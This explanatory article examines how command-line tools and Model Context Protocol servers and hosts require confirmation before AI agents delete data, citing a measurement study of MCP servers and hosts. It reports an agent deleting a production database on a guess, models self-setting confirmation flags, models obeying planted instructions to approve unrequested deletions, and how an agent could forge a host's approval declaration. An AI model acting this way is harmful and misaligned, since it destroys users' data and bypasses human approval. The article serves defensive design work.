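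Poehnelt built a command-line tool for Google Workspace, Google's office programs, to treat agents as untrusted callers. The tool rejects file paths that lead out of the working folder, invisible control characters, and IDs that contain `?` or `#`, which models sometimes invent. The program's code enforces these checks, but the rule to confirm with the user before writing or deleting is a line in a skill file, which the model may not follow. The tool's dry run validates the request without contacting Google, so it can catch a malformed ID but not a well-formed ID that belongs to the wrong file. A dry run that looks up the target, as in rararulab's example that reports `"target": "prod"`, is more useful, especially if a person sees the result.

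### Keeping --force for failures, or making the dry run the default

Cloudflare requires `--force` on all its commands and bans `--skip-confirmations`. It argues that agents expect command-line tools to be consistent, so a model that has used `get` in one command will try `get` in the next. If that is right, a model that has learned to add `--force` to every routine deletion may also add it in Git, where the flag can remove a colleague's commits from the server. This is a prediction, not a measurement.

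The alternative is the older distinction that Google and APT use, in which `--yes` answers the confirmation prompt and `--force` overrides a failed check. For example, `mycli db delete orders --yes` might stop because twelve applications are still connected to the database. The check works even though the agent has already answered the prompt, because it depends on a fact the tool can look up and not on anyone's attention.

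If a company uses the same name for the confirmation flag in all its tools, a single ask rule in Claude Code can cover them all, whichever name it picks.

Some developers prefer to make the dry run the default and require a separate flag, such as `--commit`, to carry out the change. A caller who forgets the flag then gets a preview instead of a deletion. This has the same weakness as requiring `-f` for `git clean`, because a model that has learned the flag includes it the first time and never gets the preview.

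A tool can close that gap by printing a code with the preview and accepting `--commit` only with that code. The preview must then run first, and the tool can reject the code if the target has since changed, which makes this a form of plan-bound approval. But the agent receives the code and can copy it into the next command without showing anyone the preview or the code.

### Lessons from apt and Heroku

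The designers of older tools had already found that one broad flag works badly. The manual entry for APT's `--force-yes` called the flag dangerous and warned that it could destroy the system. Axel Beckert still asked for a clearer warning in January 2015 (Debian *Bug#776562*, 2016). He explained that people took "dangerous" to mean that software might stop working, and did not realize that the flag also let APT install packages whose origin it could not authenticate. Such a package could come from an attacker and leave no visible sign. One of the two tools he named, xen-tools, had had the resulting fault since 2005.

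A year later the APT developer Julian Andres Klode closed the report because APT had by then replaced `--force-yes` with narrower flags such as `--allow-unauthenticated`. A model can type a narrower flag just as easily, so the change doesn't restrain an agent. But anyone reading the command, or writing a rule to block it, can see which risk the caller is accepting.

Heroku, a company that hosts applications, warns that deleting an application is irreversible and requires the application's name as confirmation. When a user runs `heroku apps:destroy -a my-app`, the tool warns that it will delete the application and its add-ons. According to *【Heroku】アプリを削除したい!(Heroku CLI)* (2022), it then prints "To proceed, type my-app or re-run this command with --confirm my-app". *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommends the same design for severe deletions.

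A person who types the name may notice that the command is aimed at a different application from the one they had in mind. A script removes that benefit. akkijp, in *Delete all heroku apps from bash terminal*, published a single line that deletes every application in an account:

`for app in $(heroku apps); do heroku apps:destroy --app $app --confirm $app; done`

The shell fills in the target and the confirmation from the same variable, so they can never differ. With a model, the value of the match depends on where the name came from:

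| Where the model got the name | What a match shows |
|---|---|
| the tool's own error message | the model read the error |
| the list or variable that also supplied the target | nothing |
| the user's request | the target has the name that the user gave |

Only the last case offers any protection. If a user asks for the deletion of `shop-test` but a settings file points to `shop-live`, the command fails when the agent passes `--confirm shop-test`. Heroku's error message undermines this protection because it includes the name that would make the command succeed. If the message showed only that the names did not match, the agent would have to find out why.

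Requiring the agent to type the target's name can therefore test what the model believes about the target, though it doesn't prove consent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If Railway's API had required the environment's name along with the volume's ID, an agent acting on that guess would have sent "staging" with a production volume's ID, and the request would have failed.

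### How the Model Context Protocol asks a person

Agents also reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Prisma's discontinued reset tool used. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model, such as a tool that deletes a record. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding agent or a chat program. It runs the model and passes the model's tool calls to the servers.

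A destructive call can reach a person at two points. The host can show a permission prompt before it passes the call on. The server can use elicitation, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines as a way for a server to request information from the user through the host. For a deletion, it works like this:

1. The model calls the tool.
2. Instead of deleting anything, the server replies that it needs input, and includes a message and a small form.
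3. The host shows the form to the user, who can accept, decline, or close it without choosing.
4. The host sends the call again with the user's response attached.
5. The server deletes the record or leaves it alone.

In this design, the answer comes from the host's form, so the model cannot write it. The host must support elicitation, and it declares on every request whether it does. A server must not send a form to a host that does not support it. The server uses this declaration as a command-line tool uses `isatty`, to check whether it can prompt, but a pseudo-terminal cannot distort the declaration.

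Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) strongly recommends ("SHOULD"), but does not require, that there always be a person who can deny a tool call. A server must be able to handle a declined form or a host that fails to process it, but the specification doesn't settle whether the server should then go ahead or refuse. A host may use a tool's `destructiveHint` annotation, which the server sets, to decide when to prompt, but it must treat annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

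### What the servers do

In November 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how often anyone asks. They took 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and 800 drawn at random from the rest, and read the code without running it. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Then they sorted the destructive tools into five tiers:

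| Tier | What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | nothing | 70% |
| T1 | marks the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | requires something the model can supply, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | asks the user, but goes ahead if the host cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

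The first two rows add up to the study's main estimate, that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%).

A program searched the code for destructive tools by name, description and annotation, and two language models then sorted a sample of the results into tiers. The models agreed on 95% of the tiers. Two people independently checked 60 tools and reached the same tier for 58. The people were less likely to call an action destructive because they considered some, such as renaming a project, reversible.

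The search was the weaker step. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the search had missed 83% of the destructive ones, nearly all of which had no confirmation. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on those 40 repositories. It stays between 87% and 91% if any one of them is left out, so it seems robust, but the split between tools with and without an annotation is much less certain.

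Elicitation is rare. Only 21 of the 1,000 repositories used it before a destructive action, and in 19 of them, with 168 tools, it was on by default. What those 168 tools do when the host cannot relay the question is the clearest finding on failing open and failing closed:

- 38 refuse.
- 100 fall back to a flag or similar argument that the model can set.
- 30 go ahead.

130 of the 168 tools (77%) can still run without a person, and 13 of the 19 repositories had at least one such tool. Yao and colleagues do not give the number of tools per repository in each group, and one large server could account for a large share of the tool counts.

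Published documentation contains all three policies. *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, from the database company Couchbase, explains that a tool needing confirmation runs without it if the host does not support elicitation. This policy fails open, and an administrator who has listed the tools that need confirmation may not notice that the setting has no effect in some hosts. *Approvals and safety*, from Harness, which sells software for building and releasing programs, describes a server that stops the operation when it cannot get confirmation.

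Without elicitation, a server documented by cappylab returns a preview and a hint to set `MCP_DRY_RUN=false` and pass `__confirm:true`. The model can add `__confirm:true` to its next call, but `MCP_DRY_RUN` is a server setting that a model normally cannot change through a tool call. Only the exact word `false` turns the dry run off, so a typo leaves the protection on. However, an operator who wants the server to do any real work has to turn the dry run off once, and after that `__confirm:true` is the only remaining check.

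Yao and colleagues also measured how readily a model sets such a flag. In 160 test runs, a user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete one note. In 135 of them, the model passed `confirm=true` on its first call, before the server had asked for it. The user did want the note deleted, so the flag was accurate, but it carried no information because the model had not checked with the user before setting it. In other runs, low-cost models read planted instructions and then set the flag for deletions the user had never requested.

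### What the hosts do

An agent's ability to set its own confirmation flag would matter little if every host prompted before a destructive call. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 popular open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. These were all 16 of the agent SDKs, which are libraries for building one's own agent, and 16 of the 25 finished applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n.

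Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI used the server's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code left the decision to a classifier. On the other 39 hosts, `destructiveHint` made no difference, so labeling a dangerous tool changes nothing for most users.

Hosts also have to choose whether to allow or block commands that need approval when no user is present. Codex CLI blocked the test deletion in such a run because nobody could approve it. Crush, which prompts in interactive use, approves calls automatically when it runs unattended.

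Server developers and host developers can each reasonably believe that the other side asks for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default because, its developers write, MCP hosts already hold back destructive calls. SDK makers leave approval to the people who build applications with the SDKs, and 12 of the 16 SDKs offer some way to add it. If a server offers a tool that drops a database, asks for confirmation through elicitation, and goes ahead when it cannot ask, a user who connects it to Cline gets no prompt, because Cline neither asks for confirmation itself nor relays elicitation.

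To estimate how common this is, Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 sampled destructive tools with each host. Of the pairs with the 25 applications, 60.7% had no enforced human approval, and the share rose to 74.9% with all 41 hosts. The host's own prompt covered 31.9% of the application pairs, and servers prompted the user in only 2.9%.

These are shares of combinations, not of users or deletions. The result depends mostly on which host applications are on the list, since it is close to the share of them without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%). Adding seven commercial products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the result to 47.5%. The study describes fresh installations, which users can make stricter or looser. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Majeed and colleagues that found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP applications on GitHub, close to the 9 of 25 (36%) here.

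### What it would cost to close the gap

Yao and colleagues then recalculated the shares under three changes. The table gives their figures for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
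| every host prompts unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| every destructive tool asks through elicitation and refuses if it cannot | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation, MCP's own mechanism for reaching a person, barely helps because so few tools use it. Elicitation is therefore the least effective place to start.

Prompting by default works far better. A tool is marked safe if its server has annotated it as read-only or non-destructive, and the remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly annotated this way. Counting the tools that the search missed, the share rises to at least 10.6% across all hosts. It could rise further if hosts adopted the rule, since server authors whose users complain about prompts would have a reason to mark more tools as safe. Yao and colleagues suggest exempting only read-only tools, which would catch some false labels but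 cause more prompts.

Users would face unnecessary prompts much more often, in 82.6% of harmless pairs instead of 32.5%. These figures cover only harmless tools that the search program had flagged as suspicious. An ordinary lookup tool whose author never added an annotation would also trigger a prompt. The study measures whether a person is asked, not whether they read the question, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Some of the improvement from 60.7% to 5.4% would therefore not stop dangerous commands from running.

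If every server failed closed, there would be no unapproved deletions, but most combinations would be useless, which probably explains why so many authors chose a fallback. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of pairs would also end in a needless refusal, because the server cannot detect that the user already agreed to the host's prompt.

Yao and colleagues propose letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers refuse only when nobody has asked a human. This is the most promising of the proposals because it would avoid both asking the user twice and refusing needlessly. The server would have to trust the host's declaration, which is acceptable if the host is honest. The declaration would be weak protection against an agent with a shell, which could write a small program that connects to the server and declares whatever the server requires.

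### When a confirmation comes from a person

Yao and colleagues count a confirmation only if the decision comes from outside the model. That rules out most of the conventions that command-line tools have used, and it makes the others depend on what the agent can reach:

| Evidence of agreement | Can the agent produce it? |
|---|---|
| `y` typed at a terminal | yes, if it can send text to the session |
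| `--yes`, `--force`, `confirm=true` or a consent variable | yes |
| the target's name, or a code from a preview | yes, by copying it |
| an answer in the host's own dialog | no, unless it can act as the host |
| approval on a web page under the user's login | no, unless it controls a browser with that login |
| a one-time code from the user's phone | no, unless it can read the phone's messages |

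None of the last three is inherently safe, because approval must require something the agent does not have. Connecting more accounts to an agent leaves fewer ways to prove that the user agreed.

In MCP's URL-mode elicitation, the server sends the user to a web page outside the host, and whatever the user enters there never passes through the host or the model. The specification intends this mode for passwords, payments and similar matters, but a server could also use it to have the user approve a deletion. The host's "accept" response means only that the user agreed to open the page. A server that took this as approval would delete the data before the user had read anything, so it has to check its own record of what the user did on the page. The server must also tie the request to one user's identity and must not send an address that logs in whoever opens it.

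The person also has to approve the specific action that will run. If a dialog shows only "Allow this tool?", the person can approve deleting the wrong database by mistake. The server can ask a better question than the host because it can look up the database's name, size and date of last change and include them. The server should then treat the answer as a plan-bound approval of that one deletion.

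A command-line tool for a hosted service could do the same without a blocking question. `mycli db delete orders` would record a pending deletion and immediately return JSON with a notice that approval is required and the address of a page where the user can read the details and agree. The command would have no flag to skip the approval. The agent could pass the address on to the user, continue with other work and check the result later.

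This design suits severe deletions. If every routine command required it, people would soon learn to approve without reading. A nightly script has no user to send to the page, so it would need its own credentials, limited to the deletions it was written for. The design also needs a server that can hold the request. When `rm` deletes a file on the user's own disk, there is no such server, and only the agent program or the operating system can make the command wait for a person.
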